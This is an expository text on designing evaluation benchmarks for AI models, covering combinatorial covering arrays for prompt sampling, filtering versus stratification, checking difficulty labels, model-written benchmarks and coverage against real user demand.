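Once each axis has levels, the designer has to decide which combinations to test. A benchmark might have eight domains and three levels each of difficulty (easy, medium, hard), specificity (vague, partly specified, precise) and complexity (few, several or many demands). That makes 8 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 216 combinations, so ten prompts for each comes to 2,160.

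This full grid is the most informative plan because it gives every cell its own score, though a score based on ten prompts is rough. It also takes a long time to build. If each prompt takes 15 minutes to write and check, the set takes 540 hours. Extra axes multiply that time, and a fourth axis with three levels, such as output length, would raise the number of cells to 648.

### Covering every pair with 24 prompts

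Software testers have the same problem with programs that have many settings. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, describe an application that has to run with three operating systems, two browsers, two network protocols, two processors and three databases. There are 72 combinations, but ten tests are enough to cover every pair of components, such as a particular browser with a particular database, at least once. Such a list of tests is called a covering array of strength two. An array of strength three covers every triple.

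The method works because few software failures depend on many settings at once. In a NASA system that Kuhn and colleagues describe, 67% of failures depended on a single value, and 93% depended on at most two. They still warn that testing only pairs may miss 10% to 40% of bugs, or more.

The benchmark needs at least 24 prompts to cover every pair. Eight domains and three difficulty levels already make 24 pairs, and each prompt covers only one of them. Twenty-four is also enough, and the designer can build the set by hand:

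1. Give each domain one easy, one medium and one hard prompt.
2. In the first domain, let specificity and complexity rise with difficulty.
3. In the second, move specificity up one level and complexity up two, returning to the bottom after the top level.
4. In the third, move specificity up two levels and complexity up one.
5. Give each of the other five domains a different pair of shifts.

The first three domains then look like this:

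| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Law** | vague, few demands | partly specified, several | precise, many |
| **Medicine** | partly specified, many | precise, few | vague, several |
| **Cookery** | precise, several | vague, many | partly specified, few |

These nine prompts include every pairing of difficulty with specificity, difficulty with complexity, and specificity with complexity. Each domain also has every level of every axis once. The other five domains could reuse any of the three patterns, but the full set would then cover only nine of the 27 combinations of difficulty, specificity and complexity. There are nine possible patterns, and giving each domain a different one covers 24 combinations.

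Covering every triple takes at least 72 prompts, because eight domains, three difficulty levels and three specificity levels make 72 triples. Each domain gets nine prompts, one for each combination of difficulty and specificity. The designer assigns complexity to these nine with a Latin square, a grid in which each level appears once in every row and column. Raising every complexity level by one, with the highest becoming the lowest, gives a second version of the square, and repeating the shift gives a third. Together, the three versions cover all 27 combinations of difficulty, specificity and complexity, so the designer uses each version in two or three domains.

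| Plan | Prompts | Cells reached | Pairs covered | Triples covered | Prompts per difficulty level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten per cell | 2,160 | 216 | all 99 | all 243 | 720 |
| Every triple | 72 | 72 | all 99 | all 243 | 24 |
| Every pair | 24 | 24 | all 99 | 96 | 8 |

Extra axes add few prompts to a covering array. A fourth axis with three levels would triple the full grid, but 24 prompts would still cover every pair of levels.

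### What the smaller plans give up

The 24-prompt set has one prompt in each of 24 cells and none in the other 192, so the designer can't use it to estimate a score for each cell. The designer could try to predict the missing scores by subtracting one fixed amount for hard prompts and another for vague ones, but this works only if vagueness lowers scores as much on easy prompts as on hard ones. Testing that assumption was a main reason for crossing the axes.

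The 72-prompt set is better for comparing averages. *Combinatorial Testing for Software Used in Metrology* (Kacker, Kuhn and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes covering arrays, where each combination appears at least once, from orthogonal arrays, where each appears equally often. Orthogonal arrays suit experiments that measure a response, such as crop yields, while a tester looking for failures only needs each combination once. The 72-prompt set is orthogonal for pairs of values. Its easy and hard prompts have the same mix of domains, specificity and complexity, so a difference between their averages can't come from the mix.

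A single prompt is also weaker evidence than a single software test. "Windows XP with Firefox" largely determines what the tester has to run, but "law, hard" describes countless prompts, and a system may pass only some of them. If a system fails 30% of hard legal prompts, the 24-prompt set, which includes only one, will miss the problem 70% of the time.

When the system fails a prompt, the reason may be unclear. If it fails the hard, precise legal prompt with many demands, the cause could be any one of those four values, any combination of them (15 possibilities in all), or something peculiar to that prompt. Software testers narrow down the causes by looking at which tests passed. That works less well here, because the system might have failed a different prompt from a cell it passed. The designer has to write more versions of the failed prompt, changing one value at a time.

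Researchers have tried these arrays on generative models. *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing* uses a related kind of array to reorder the options in multiple-choice questions. It found numerous weaknesses in GPT-3.5 Turbo with relatively few tests.

A tougher trial comes from Wan and Wang (2026), in *M3-Test*, who studied models that answer questions about images. They altered the image in five ways and the wording of the question in five ways, at four strengths each, giving 400 combinations per question. Two Qwen models answered some questions correctly after every separate alteration, but 26% to 29% of those questions failed under at least one combination. The researchers then compared ways of finding these vulnerable questions with only 25 combinations each:

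| How the 25 combinations were chosen | Vulnerable questions found |
|---|---|
| Pairwise covering array | 53–57% |
| Strongest alterations first | 65–68% |
| Order learned from other models' failures | about 80% |

The array probably did worse because it included tests of mild alterations that rarely caused failures. A covering array makes sense when the designer has no idea where a system will fail, but a plan based on earlier results can be better.

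### Qwen-Image-Bench: balancing 56 facets

Some benchmarks balance individual properties without trying to cover every pair. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-Bench*, test image generators on 56 facets, such as text accuracy, anatomical fidelity and game design. The facets belong to five broader "pillars": quality, aesthetics, alignment with the prompt, real-world fidelity and creative generation. A prompt can test several facets at once, so they work more like 56 switches than like axes with one value each. The researchers built the set in four steps:

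1. *Sampling.* They chose at least three facets for each prompt, from at least three pillars where possible. A balancing rule kept the number of visits to each facet, and to each pillar, roughly equal.
2. *Drafting.* Two language models, Qwen3-Max and ChatGPT-5.2, wrote matching English and Chinese versions and noted how each facet appeared in them.
3. *Review.* Professional artists discarded or rewrote weak drafts and checked that each prompt really tested its facets.
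4. *Lengthening.* A language model expanded prompts into long versions, which could add up to five facets. The boundary between short and long was 235 characters in English and 70 in Chinese.

The finished set has 1,000 prompts, 500 short and 500 long, all in both languages. Even with only three facets per prompt, each facet would appear in about 54 prompts. But some of the 1,540 possible pairs of facets may never appear, because the rule balances facets and pillars rather than pairs.

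The prompts in the two languages are otherwise matched, so the comparison is fairly clean. The ranking of 18 image generators hardly changed from one language to the other. The models fell into the same five tiers, and GPT Image 1.5 and Nano Banana 2.0 swapped second and third place.

Comparing short and long prompts is harder. A generator might do worse on long prompts because they have more words or because they contain more facets to get right. To separate these effects, the designer would need some long prompts that add words without adding facets.

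The balanced facets also show where generators differ. On the Chinese prompts, the gap between the best and worst models was 31 points for creative generation but only 10 for quality.

### Impossible and rare cells

Some combinations make no sense. A landscape prompt can't test fashion styling, so the judge in Qwen-Image-Bench marks that facet "not applicable" and the average leaves it out.

Covering arrays need more care, because each prompt covers several pairs. If an easy prompt can't make many demands, the easy medical prompt in the table above is invalid, but deleting it would also remove the only prompt that pairs medicine with "easy" or with "partly specified". Kacker and colleagues advise excluding invalid combinations while building the array, which their program ACTS can do automatically. In this example, the designer can rearrange the levels within each domain and still fit all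 the remaining pairs into 24 prompts. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) lists several other programs that generate covering arrays, including PICT and CASA.

Whether a cell is impossible can depend on the models. Suppose "many" means 20 demands and "easy" means that a stated group of models meets all of them at least 80% of the time. If the demands are independent and equally hard, the models have to meet each one about 99% of the time. The best image generator in the original GenEval 2 tests met about 85% of the demands. The cell may therefore be empty for today's models and fill as models improve.

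Designers can also disagree about which combinations are impossible. *Trade-offs in Image Generation* (2025) introduced TRIG-Bench, whose 13,200 text-to-image prompts each test two dimensions together. It excludes three of the 45 possible pairs as incompatible: ambiguity with toxicity, ambiguity with bias, and toxicity with bias. It isn't obvious why an ambiguous prompt couldn't also produce a toxic image. A designer who leaves a cell empty should record the reason, so that someone else can try to fill it.

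Many other cells are possible but rare. For example, the prompt "Draw some kitchen thing with a colour, a pattern, a mood, a season and a bit of movement" is vague but has many requirements. Hardly anyone would write it, because people with that many requirements usually describe what they want specifically.

There is some evidence of how strongly such properties go together in real use. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo check 75,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers. It looked for seven qualities:

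| Quality | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| Real-world application | 87.9% |
| Domain knowledge | 63.4% |
| Specificity | 57.3% |
| Technical accuracy | 39.0% |
| Complexity | 35.0% |
| Problem-solving | 34.9% |
| Creativity | 26.1% |

If these qualities were independent, about 4% of prompts would have six or more of them, but 17.9% did. Only 0.2% had all seven, about half of what independence would predict, perhaps because prompts that need creativity seldom need technical accuracy as well. Some of the overlap may come from the labelling, since the model assessed all seven qualities in one response.

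A full grid gives rare combinations as many prompts as common ones, so its unweighted average score is a poor guide to performance in typical use. Raunak, Kuhn and colleagues (2024) say in *Ensuring Reliability Through Combinatorial Coverage Measures* that testers also need to measure how well their tests represent real-world inputs.

Rare combinations are still useful for diagnosis. If every prompt with many demands is also precise, the results can't show whether a system struggles with the number of demands or with the precision. Separating these effects requires some vague prompts with many demands and some precise prompts with few. It seems best to include a modest number of these and either report them separately or give them little weight in the overall score.

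### BenchBuilder: choosing from real prompts

BenchBuilder, the method behind those seven qualities, avoids prompts that nobody would write by choosing from ones that people have already written. Li and colleagues used it to make Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of 500 prompts for language models:

1. They started with 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena and removed duplicates, conversations with several turns, and prompts that weren't in English.
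2. They clustered the rest into 4,000 topics.
3. GPT-4-Turbo gave each prompt one point for each of the seven qualities.
4. They discarded prompts with fewer than six points and topics with an average below five, which left more than 500 topics.
5. They picked 250 of those topics at random and drew two prompts from each.

*Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Chiang and Dunlap, 2024) gives examples of prompts scored on similar criteria. "Hello" gets no points, "what is cake" gets one, and a request for a hydroponic lettuce solution with the precise amount of each nutrient gets six.

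Arena-Hard-Auto was designed to separate models cheaply and rank them much as human voters would. In a test on 20 models, it gave non-overlapping confidence intervals for 87.4% of model pairs, compared with 22.6% for MT-Bench, an older and smaller set.

The researchers also applied BenchBuilder to 150,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They compared the resulting 250 prompts with 250 drawn at random, using GPT-4-Turbo as the judge:

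| | Filtered prompts | Random prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with human voters | 91.5% | 45.5% |
| Pairs of models confidently separated | 86.7% | 75.6% |

The filter also helped on Chatbot Arena's own prompts. Arena-Hard-Auto's ranking had a 94.7% correlation with the voters' ranking, compared with 64.7% and 72.5% for two random sets of 500 prompts.

Some of the advantage probably comes from removing prompts that nearly every model answers well, since these add noise. But noise can't fully explain the WildChat result. The random set confidently separated three-quarters of the pairs, so a correlation of only 45.5% means it ranked some of those pairs differently from the voters. GPT-4-Turbo may have judged answers to simple prompts differently from people, or the models' relative strengths may have differed on those prompts.

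The voters' ranking also came from Chatbot Arena, whose visitors may make different requests than WildChat's users do. The comparison is good evidence that filtering helps to predict Chatbot Arena's ranking, but not that the filtered set is a better sample of what WildChat's users ask.

### Filtering and stratifying

BenchBuilder spreads its prompts across topics but filters them by seven qualities, including specificity and complexity. A prompt can lack at most one of the seven, so BenchBuilder excludes any prompt that is both vague and simple. A stratified plan instead treats specificity and complexity as axes and samples every level of each.

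In the 216-cell example, a strict filter that kept only precise prompts with many demands would leave 24 cells, one for each combination of domain and difficulty level. The pairwise covering array also uses 24 cells, but they include vague, partly specified and precise prompts with few, several and many demands. The filtered set could give a better ranking of strong models, but it couldn't show whether any of them does worse when a prompt is vague.

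Filtering can also change how two models compare. Li, Chiang and Dunlap applied their criteria to over a million Chatbot Arena prompts and made a separate ranking from the roughly 20% that scored six or more. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, performed about as well as an early version of GPT-4 on English prompts overall but fell well behind on the hard ones. A stratified set can provide both results, so it can help people choose a model for either everyday questions or technical users.

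To validate BenchBuilder, its researchers drew a small stratified sample of 50 prompts at each score from zero to seven and compared three pairs of models on it. The gap between the models in each pair became clearer as the score rose. This supports using the filter to rank models, but the researchers could find the pattern only by testing the low-scoring prompts that the filter removes.

A filter based on several qualities can also accidentally exclude some kinds of prompt. Since creativity rarely appears alongside all the other qualities, a threshold of six probably removes most creative prompts. Arena-Hard-Auto consists mostly of technical problem-solving and overrepresents coding. Its second version has 500 new hard prompts and a separate set of 250 creative-writing prompts, according to SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena*.

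Designers can combine the two approaches by stratifying prompts first and then filtering within each cell. They would compare vague, simple prompts only with one another and keep those that best separate the models. This would probably remove "hello" but keep "design a logo for a bakery".

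## Whether prompts match the labels they carry

A sampling plan may call for fifty legal prompts that are both hard and vague, but the prompts in that cell may be neither. Suppose someone writes "My landlord won't return my deposit. What should I do?" This is vague, but most current models can probably give a decent general answer, so it isn't hard. It would be harder if the user added that the landlord has sold the flat, that two of the three tenants have moved abroad and that nobody signed the lease. But those facts would also make it much less vague, so the prompt would belong in a different cell.

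### What wrong labels do to scores

Suppose 15% of the prompts in a cell labelled "hard" are really easy. A model that succeeds on 40% of hard prompts and 80% of easy ones will score

0.85 × 40% + 0.15 × 80% = 46%

which makes it look six points better at hard prompts than it is. If 15% of the "easy" cell is really hard, that cell will read 74%, and the apparent gap between easy and hard prompts will shrink from 40 points to 28.

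Wrong labels can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a second model succeeds on 43% of hard prompts and 50% of easy ones. It does better than the first model on hard prompts but scores 44% on the mislabelled cell, two points lower than the first model.

A designer who knows the share of wrong labels can correct for them, but checking a small sample gives only a rough estimate of that share. If three of 20 randomly chosen prompts turn out to be mislabeled, the true share could plausibly be from about 5% to 36%.

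### Whether declared difficulty predicts results

Language models seem poor at labelling the difficulty of their own questions. An and Wang (2026), in *Student Use of LLMs and the Limits of AI-Generated Question Difficulty*, had two small models write multiple-choice questions for data science courses, in sets of two easy, two medium and two hard. Students answered 311 of the questions in class. The rank correlation between the labels and the students' error rates was 0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order. The questions labelled harder were longer and more often contained numbers.

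About 70% of the questions had no wrong answers, so there was little variation for the labels to predict. The correlation might be higher in a class that found the material harder. Still, most of the questions labelled "hard" were probably easy for these students.

Length may also mislead models that rate other people's questions. In *QuantumBench* (2025), human experts placed most questions at level 2 or 3 out of 5, while a language model spread them almost evenly over levels 2 to 4. The researchers suspect that long descriptions and equations made some elementary problems look hard.

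Labels that people assign can also fail to predict difficulty. Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, graded 406 questions on Indian financial regulation by the number of reasoning steps they required. The grades predicted difficulty for only three of 12 models. One likely reason is that the grades mainly reflect what people find hard, which *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) says of human labels in general.

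The evidence is more favourable for MATH, a set of competition problems with five human-assigned difficulty levels. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) estimated the difficulty of 500 of its problems from models' results. The median estimate generally rose with the human level, with exceptions in geometry and algebra, and the estimates were more spread out at the higher levels. Human levels may therefore be good enough for comparing large groups of problems, but not for predicting whether a model will fail a particular one.

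### BenchMaker: what goes wrong when a model writes the benchmark

Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, studied benchmarks that a language model writes from a short description of the task. They used ten criteria:

- *Validity*: whether the stored answers are correct, and whether the prompts are relevant to the task.
- *Diversity*: how much the prompts vary in wording, in meaning and in which models pass them.
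- *Difficulty*: whether the difficulty labels match models' error rates, and how hard the hardest prompts are.
- *The whole benchmark*: whether its scores agree with those of a human-written benchmark, whether they stay the same when someone rewords the description, and how much time and money it takes to make.

A simple request to GPT-4o mini for maths problems gave poor results on several of these. The researchers then built a system called BenchMaker to fix the faults:

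| | Human-written (MATH) | Simple request | BenchMaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness of answers (MATH = 1) | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Variety of wording | 8.0 | 7.1 | 8.9 |
| Variety of meaning | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Correlation of difficulty labels with error rates | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| Error rate on the hardest prompts | 65% | 57% | 65% |
| Correlation of models' scores with their MATH scores | – | 0.65 | 0.93 |

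BenchMaker has four main remedies:

1. *For variety*, it gives the model randomly chosen attributes for each question. The model writes five candidates, and the system keeps the one whose wording differs most from earlier questions.
2. *For wrong answers*, the model checks each step as it writes and starts again if it finds an error. It then solves the finished question several times. If its most common answer differs from the stored one, it compares the reasoning behind the two and chooses between them. These checks raised correctness from 0.66 to 0.99, though later steps lowered it again.
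3. *For difficulty labels*, the system uses the share of the model's own attempts that disagree with the stored answer. This raised the correlation with error rates from 0.20 to 0.42.
4. *For harder questions*, the model sees some of the hardest questions so far, along with suggested ways to increase difficulty, and tries to write a harder one. The error rate on the hardest group rose from 43% to 65%.

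The third remedy relabelled the questions without changing them. BenchMaker is therefore better evidence that a model can sort questions by difficulty after trying them than that it can write questions of a requested difficulty. A designer who needs fifty hard prompts may have to generate many more and keep the ones that turn out to be hard.

Wrong stored answers can make questions look hard, as they can with filters that keep the prompts models fail. Wrong answers may also explain why the error rate on the hardest group fell from 55% to 43% as the system corrected the answers. Yuan and colleagues checked 80 finished questions by hand and found three with wrong answers and three that were confusing, so 7.5% were faulty.

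The 0.93 correlation with human-written benchmarks is encouraging, but it doesn't show that BenchMaker can rank models of similar ability. The 21 models in the test ranged from one with 1.5 billion parameters to the far larger DeepSeek-V3, and even a crude test could separate many of them.

The method also works for some open-ended tasks. For creative writing, a judge scores the outputs against a rubric, and the system bases its difficulty labels on the average score. The labels correlated with models' results at 0.42, close to the figure for maths. Each prompt cost about 11 cents, compared with half a cent for a maths problem, partly because of the extra judging.

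### BenchBench: giving models quotas to fill

*BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models fill a sampling plan. Each model received a list of topics and terms from an existing benchmark, with quotas for topic, question format, deliberately tricky questions and difficulty. Difficulty ran from L1 (simple recall) to L5 (very hard multi-step reasoning). After each batch, the system checked which quotas were still short and requested more questions for them.

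A panel of at least ten models then answered the questions, and automatic checks removed those that were ambiguous, broke the rules or had wrong answers, leaving 14,893 of the 16,669 questions. The checks removed 4% of the L1 questions and 20% of the L5 ones, so a designer who wants 50 usable L5 questions would need to request about 63.

Zheng and colleagues argue that many questions seem hard only because they are ambiguous or faulty. They found that models whose questions failed the checks more often also tended to write questions that were worse at separating strong models from weak ones. The correlation (−0.62) comes from only six models, so it is weak evidence. The high removal rate at L5 fits the same explanation, but some of the removed questions may have been sound. Yuan and colleagues found that a judge model gave harder MATH problems lower marks for correctness, even though the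 stored answers to those problems should nearly all be right.

Meeting a quota also guarantees only the number of prompts labeled at each level. A model can fill its L5 quota by labeling easy questions "L5", and counting the labels won't reveal the mistake.

### How to check labels

One common check is for two people to label the same prompts independently, without seeing which cell each prompt was meant for. The share of prompts on which they agree can be misleading, because two people who call almost everything "vague" will agree often even if they choose at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

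κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each person uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

Suppose two labellers agree on 90 of 100 prompts. If each calls half the prompts vague, they would agree on 50% by chance, so kappa is 0.8. If each calls 90% of them vague, chance agreement rises to 82% and kappa falls to 0.44.

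In BenchBench's own audit, two people checked 146 questions for fatal flaws. They agreed on 97.3% of the questions, but Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.32. Of the five questions that either person flagged, both flagged only one. The audit suggests that fatal flaws are rare, but it doesn't show that the two people could reliably agree on which questions had them.

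Low agreement between annotators often means the definitions need work. In *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) sorted image requests by why generators fail them, such as missing knowledge of a recent event or a national flag. Two annotators labelled 2,000 failures and revised the categories until kappa exceeded 0.85, before applying them to the remaining requests. That agreement is high, but it may be slightly inflated because the annotators could tailor the definitions to those cases. Measuring agreement again on new prompts would show whether the definitions work more generally.

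Someone also has to settle the remaining disagreements, a step called adjudication. To reduce this work, *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (Li, Yuan and Xu, 2026) used two language models to label questions from 16 benchmarks by properties such as task type and the steps needed to solve them. Labels on which the models agreed received a light check, and people reviewed the disagreements. Both models may make the same mistake, such as treating every long prompt as hard, so a designer who uses this method should also have people label a random sample of the prompts on which the models agreed.

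People can agree perfectly on a difficulty label and still be wrong. To check it, the designer needs to run the prompts on a stated group of models, preferably not the ones the benchmark will rank, and compare the declared levels with the error rates. Keeping both the declared and the measured level lets later users see how hard the writer meant each prompt to be and how hard it was for those models.

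### Near-copies

Prompts can have the right labels and still provide little information if they are too similar. Suppose a designer fills a cell using the template "Write a letter asking a [landlord] to return a [deposit]", changing only the words in brackets. A model that can write one of these letters can probably write most of the others.

A standard formula from survey sampling estimates how many independent prompts a set is worth:

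effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here n is the number of prompts, m is the number from each template, and r is the correlation between results on prompts from the same template. With r = 0.5, fifty prompts, ten from each of five templates, give as much information as 50 / 5.5, or about nine, independent prompts. If results within each template are always identical, the fifty prompts give only as much information as five.

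Changing the wording may not help. When Yuan and colleagues added steps to increase variety, their measure of varied wording rose from 7.1 to 8.6, but their measure of how much prompts differ in which models pass them barely changed, going from 0.366 to 0.365.

Human-written prompts can have the same problem. Pall's 406 questions came from only 34 documents, and one document supplied 63 of them. The significance tests account for this grouping. Recording each prompt's template or source document makes this correction possible.

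Near-copies are useful for testing consistency. CondaQA, a set of reading questions about negation, pairs each question with an original passage and three edited versions. *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) reports that GPT-4-Turbo answered 77% of questions correctly on the original passages, but got all four versions right only 40% of the time. To measure consistency, the designer should score each group of versions as one unit.

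### Generated, human-written and logged prompts

Checking generated prompts can cost far more than writing them. Gill and colleagues paid $1,744 for 1,242 human answers to generated questions, with three people answering each question. That is about $4.20 per question, more than 800 times the half-cent it costs to write one with BenchMaker. Human-written prompts need checking too, so generation still saves money, but much less than one would expect from the half-cent figure.

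Generated prompts can also be too easy. Gill and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo write new versions of CondaQA and DROP, a set of reading questions about quantities. After much work on the instructions, 73% of its CondaQA questions and 89% of its DROP questions were valid, and reviewers often preferred them to the human-written originals. But five models scored 17 to 24 points higher on the generated DROP questions than on the originals, and GPT-4o ranked last on the original CondaQA questions but first on the generated ones. The samples were small and the generator dates from 2024, so newer generators may do better. Still, a reviewer's approval is clearly not enough to show that a prompt is hard.

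Logged prompts are the most realistic, but the designer can't control which taxonomy cells they fill and has to label them afterwards. As a compromise, Wang and colleagues took 31,537 entities, such as people, characters and objects, from real image requests, put them into templates, and had a language model rewrite the results to sound natural. Reviewers then removed prompts that missed their intended category. These prompts keep much of what users ask for, but their wording may still be closer to a language model's than to users'.

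Human-written prompts that have been online for years are the most likely to be in a model's training data. Prompts from private logs are less likely to be, unless the company that holds the logs trains on them. A newly generated prompt is unlikely to be in the training data word for word, but it may be an old exam question with different numbers.

Generated prompts could also favour models related to the one that wrote them, but the evidence is mixed. On one set of computer science questions in BenchBench, GPT models did 2.6 points better on questions written by a GPT model than on the others. Claude did 9.1 points worse on its own questions, though these may have been harder.

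Logged prompts are probably the best choice for common cells, and generated drafts can help fill rare ones. For the hard, vague legal cell, a designer could start with real questions from tenants, have a lawyer choose those that are difficult to answer well, and test them on several models before labelling them "hard".

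## Coverage: what is tested and what is missed

With accurate labels, a designer knows what a prompt set contains, but still has to find out what it leaves out. Coverage is the share of the relevant kinds of prompt that the set tests at all. Zhang and Kanayet (2024), in *GenAI Evaluation Maturity Framework (GEMF) to assess and improve GenAI Evaluations*, write it as a fraction:

coverage = measured segments / all segments

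A segment is one category or cell of a taxonomy, so an evaluation that measures 16 of 20 segments has 80% coverage.

### Coverage, representativeness and diversity

Coverage is easily confused with representativeness and diversity. Representativeness is how closely the proportions in the set match those in the target population. Diversity, as Zhang and Kanayet use the term, is how much each prompt adds to the others in its segment instead of repeating them.

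Suppose 60% of requests to a cookery assistant are for recipes, 25% are about substitutions, 13% are about food safety and 2% are about allergies. Three designers each write 20 prompts:

| | Recipes | Substitutions | Food safety | Allergies | Prompts of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Set A** | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | near-copies |
| **Set B** | 12 | 5 | 3 | 0 | near-copies |
| **Set C** | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | all different |

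Set A covers all four kinds of prompt, but it is repetitive, and seven of its prompts would have to change kind to match the proportions in real use. Set B nearly matches those proportions but covers only three of the four kinds. Set C is diverse, with prompts ranging from a walnut stew to a birthday cake for forty, but it covers only one kind.

Set B's gap is the most worrying because a wrong answer about allergies could do the most harm. The designer of Set A can correct its proportions later by weighting the scores, but weighting can't make up for a category with no prompts.

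Coverage can also fall when the prompts don't change. Zhang and Kanayet point out that people keep finding new uses for these systems, so they recalculate coverage at each assessment with an up-to-date taxonomy. If a taxonomy grows from 20 segments to 25, the coverage of an evaluation that measured 16 segments drops from 80% to 64%.

### How the list affects the percentage

Measured coverage depends on which list of categories the evaluator uses as the denominator. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) studied 43 benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by operating software. It used GPT-5 to match a sample of 10,288 tasks to two lists based on O\*NET, a US government database of occupations. The tasks covered 56.5% of the list of 23 job families but 85.4% of the list of 41 work skills, such as getting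 information. The figures differ mostly because a task usually belongs to one or two occupations but can use many general skills.

The number of tasks in a benchmark is a poor guide to how much work it covers. WebShop's 12,251 shopping tasks reach 8.7% of the job families, while GDPval's 220 tasks reach 47.8%. A field can also count as covered when it has few examples. Management and legal work are both covered, but they make up only 1.4% and 0.3% of the benchmark examples, even though the researchers estimate that 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital and so can be reached with software.

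*Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) also uses O\*NET's 41 work activities. It maps 452 public benchmarks to them, and these cover only 24 of the activities (59%), much lower coverage than the other study found with a tenth as many benchmarks. The two studies looked at different benchmarks, and one matched individual tasks while the other matched whole benchmarks, so coverage percentages are hard to compare across studies even when they use the same list of activities.

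Some segments can reasonably be left empty. The 17 activities that the 452 benchmarks miss are physical and managerial, and a chatbot doesn't need to be tested on physical tasks such as lifting boxes. *CoverSynth* (2026), a method for generating questions that test document search, has the evaluator first declare the intended users and their needs, then assesses coverage within that scope. This keeps irrelevant segments out of the calculation, but a designer could reach 100% by declaring a very narrow scope, so the scope should appear next to the percentage.

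### Supply and demand: images uploaded to Copilot

A list of segments doesn't show which gaps affect the most people. Ye and colleagues address this by comparing benchmarks with use. They had already sorted their 42,617 Copilot sessions by ten capabilities. For each pair of capabilities, they then calculated a supply-to-demand ratio:

ratio = share of benchmark tasks that contain the pair / share of user sessions that contain the pair

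For the top of the fraction, they collected 253 benchmark papers from a published catalogue, and GPT-5.4 extracted 1,173 tasks. Two models labelled each task with the capabilities it requires, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers removed tasks that don't involve still images, along with 17 very broad ones, which left 866. Here are five of the ten commonest pairs:

| Pair | Share of sessions | Benchmark tasks | Ratio |
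|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition and reasoning | 8.1% | 218 | 3.12 |
| Knowledge and recognition | 7.8% | 85 | 1.26 |
| Data analysis and recognition | 2.7% | 9 | 0.39 |
| Knowledge and text generation | 8.4% | 16 | 0.22 |
| Code generation and recognition | 3.9% | 3 | 0.09 |

Recognition with reasoning makes up about 25% of the benchmark tasks and 8% of the sessions, a ratio of about 3. Knowledge with text generation is the most common pair in real use. It has 16 tasks and would need about 72 for its share of the benchmark to match its share of sessions (a ratio of 1).

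Benchmarks best cover tasks that turn an image into a label, a number or a short explanation. Users often ask for a whole report or a working program. This gap makes sense if designers prefer tasks that are easy to score.

The ratio that Ye and colleagues call a measure of coverage is closer to a measure of representativeness. Each of the ten most common pairs has at least two benchmark tasks, so counting the pairs with any tasks would put their coverage at 100%. Ye and colleagues also describe any ratio of 1 or more as "strong" coverage, although a pair with a ratio of 3.12 is overrepresented about threefold. Because the ratio compares shares, it can fall even when a pair loses no tasks. Publishing another 866 tasks on recognition and reasoning would halve the ratio for code generation with recognition, which would still have its three tasks.

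The dates don't match either, because the sessions are from August and September 2024 and the benchmark catalogue runs to May 2026. Models have become much better at writing code since 2024, and people probably now ask them more often to build what an uploaded screenshot shows. If so, the current ratio for that pair could be lower than 0.09. The researchers repeated much of their usage analysis on ChatGPT sessions, but those are only a few months newer.

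The labels are uncertain too. The first two models assigned different sets of capabilities to 500 of 864 tasks, so the true value of a ratio measured as 1.26 could easily be below 1. The very low ratios are probably more reliable. A session could have at most two labels, which make one pair, while a benchmark task could have four, which make six. This difference tends to raise the benchmarks' shares, so the shortages would probably look worse if sessions and tasks had the same label limit.

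The figures for code may still exaggerate the gap somewhat. Five tasks combine code generation with recognition or reasoning, and the paper describes them as reading or lightly editing existing code. But the paper also cites Design2Code, a benchmark for generating the visible part of websites, which doesn't fit that description. Design2Code may be missing from the catalogue, or the models may have given it other labels.

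### Climate questions: topic, intent and form

Benchmark questions can also differ from users' questions on the same topic. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (Liu, Xie and Jiang, 2026) compared 3,083 questions from the ClimaQA benchmark with 6,070 that people asked chatbots. A language model labelled each question by topic, intent (what the user wants) and expected form of answer. A question could have up to three labels of each type, with the most relevant weighted most heavily, so three topics would count as one-half, one-third and one-sixth.

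The two groups differed in all three respects:

- *Topic.* Atmospheric science had a share of ClimaQA about 63 percentage points larger than its share of users' questions. ClimaQA had almost nothing on climate policy or the move to cleaner energy, which users often asked about.
- *Intent.* Looking up facts made up as much as 60% of ClimaQA, about 40 points more than among users. Users more often wanted advice or help with a piece of writing.
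- *Form.* ClimaQA mostly expected a short value, a brief statement or a choice from a list. Users mostly expected paragraphs or itemised lists.

Liu and colleagues then looked only at questions about atmospheric science, and the differences in intent and form remained. Adding questions about energy policy would therefore fix only part of the problem, because a benchmark could match users' topics perfectly and still consist almost entirely of quiz questions.

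The result applies only to one family of climate benchmarks. Language models wrote ClimaQA's questions from graduate-level textbooks, so its emphasis on science is expected. It may be a good test of textbook knowledge, but the mismatch matters when someone uses its score to predict how well a model will answer the public's questions.

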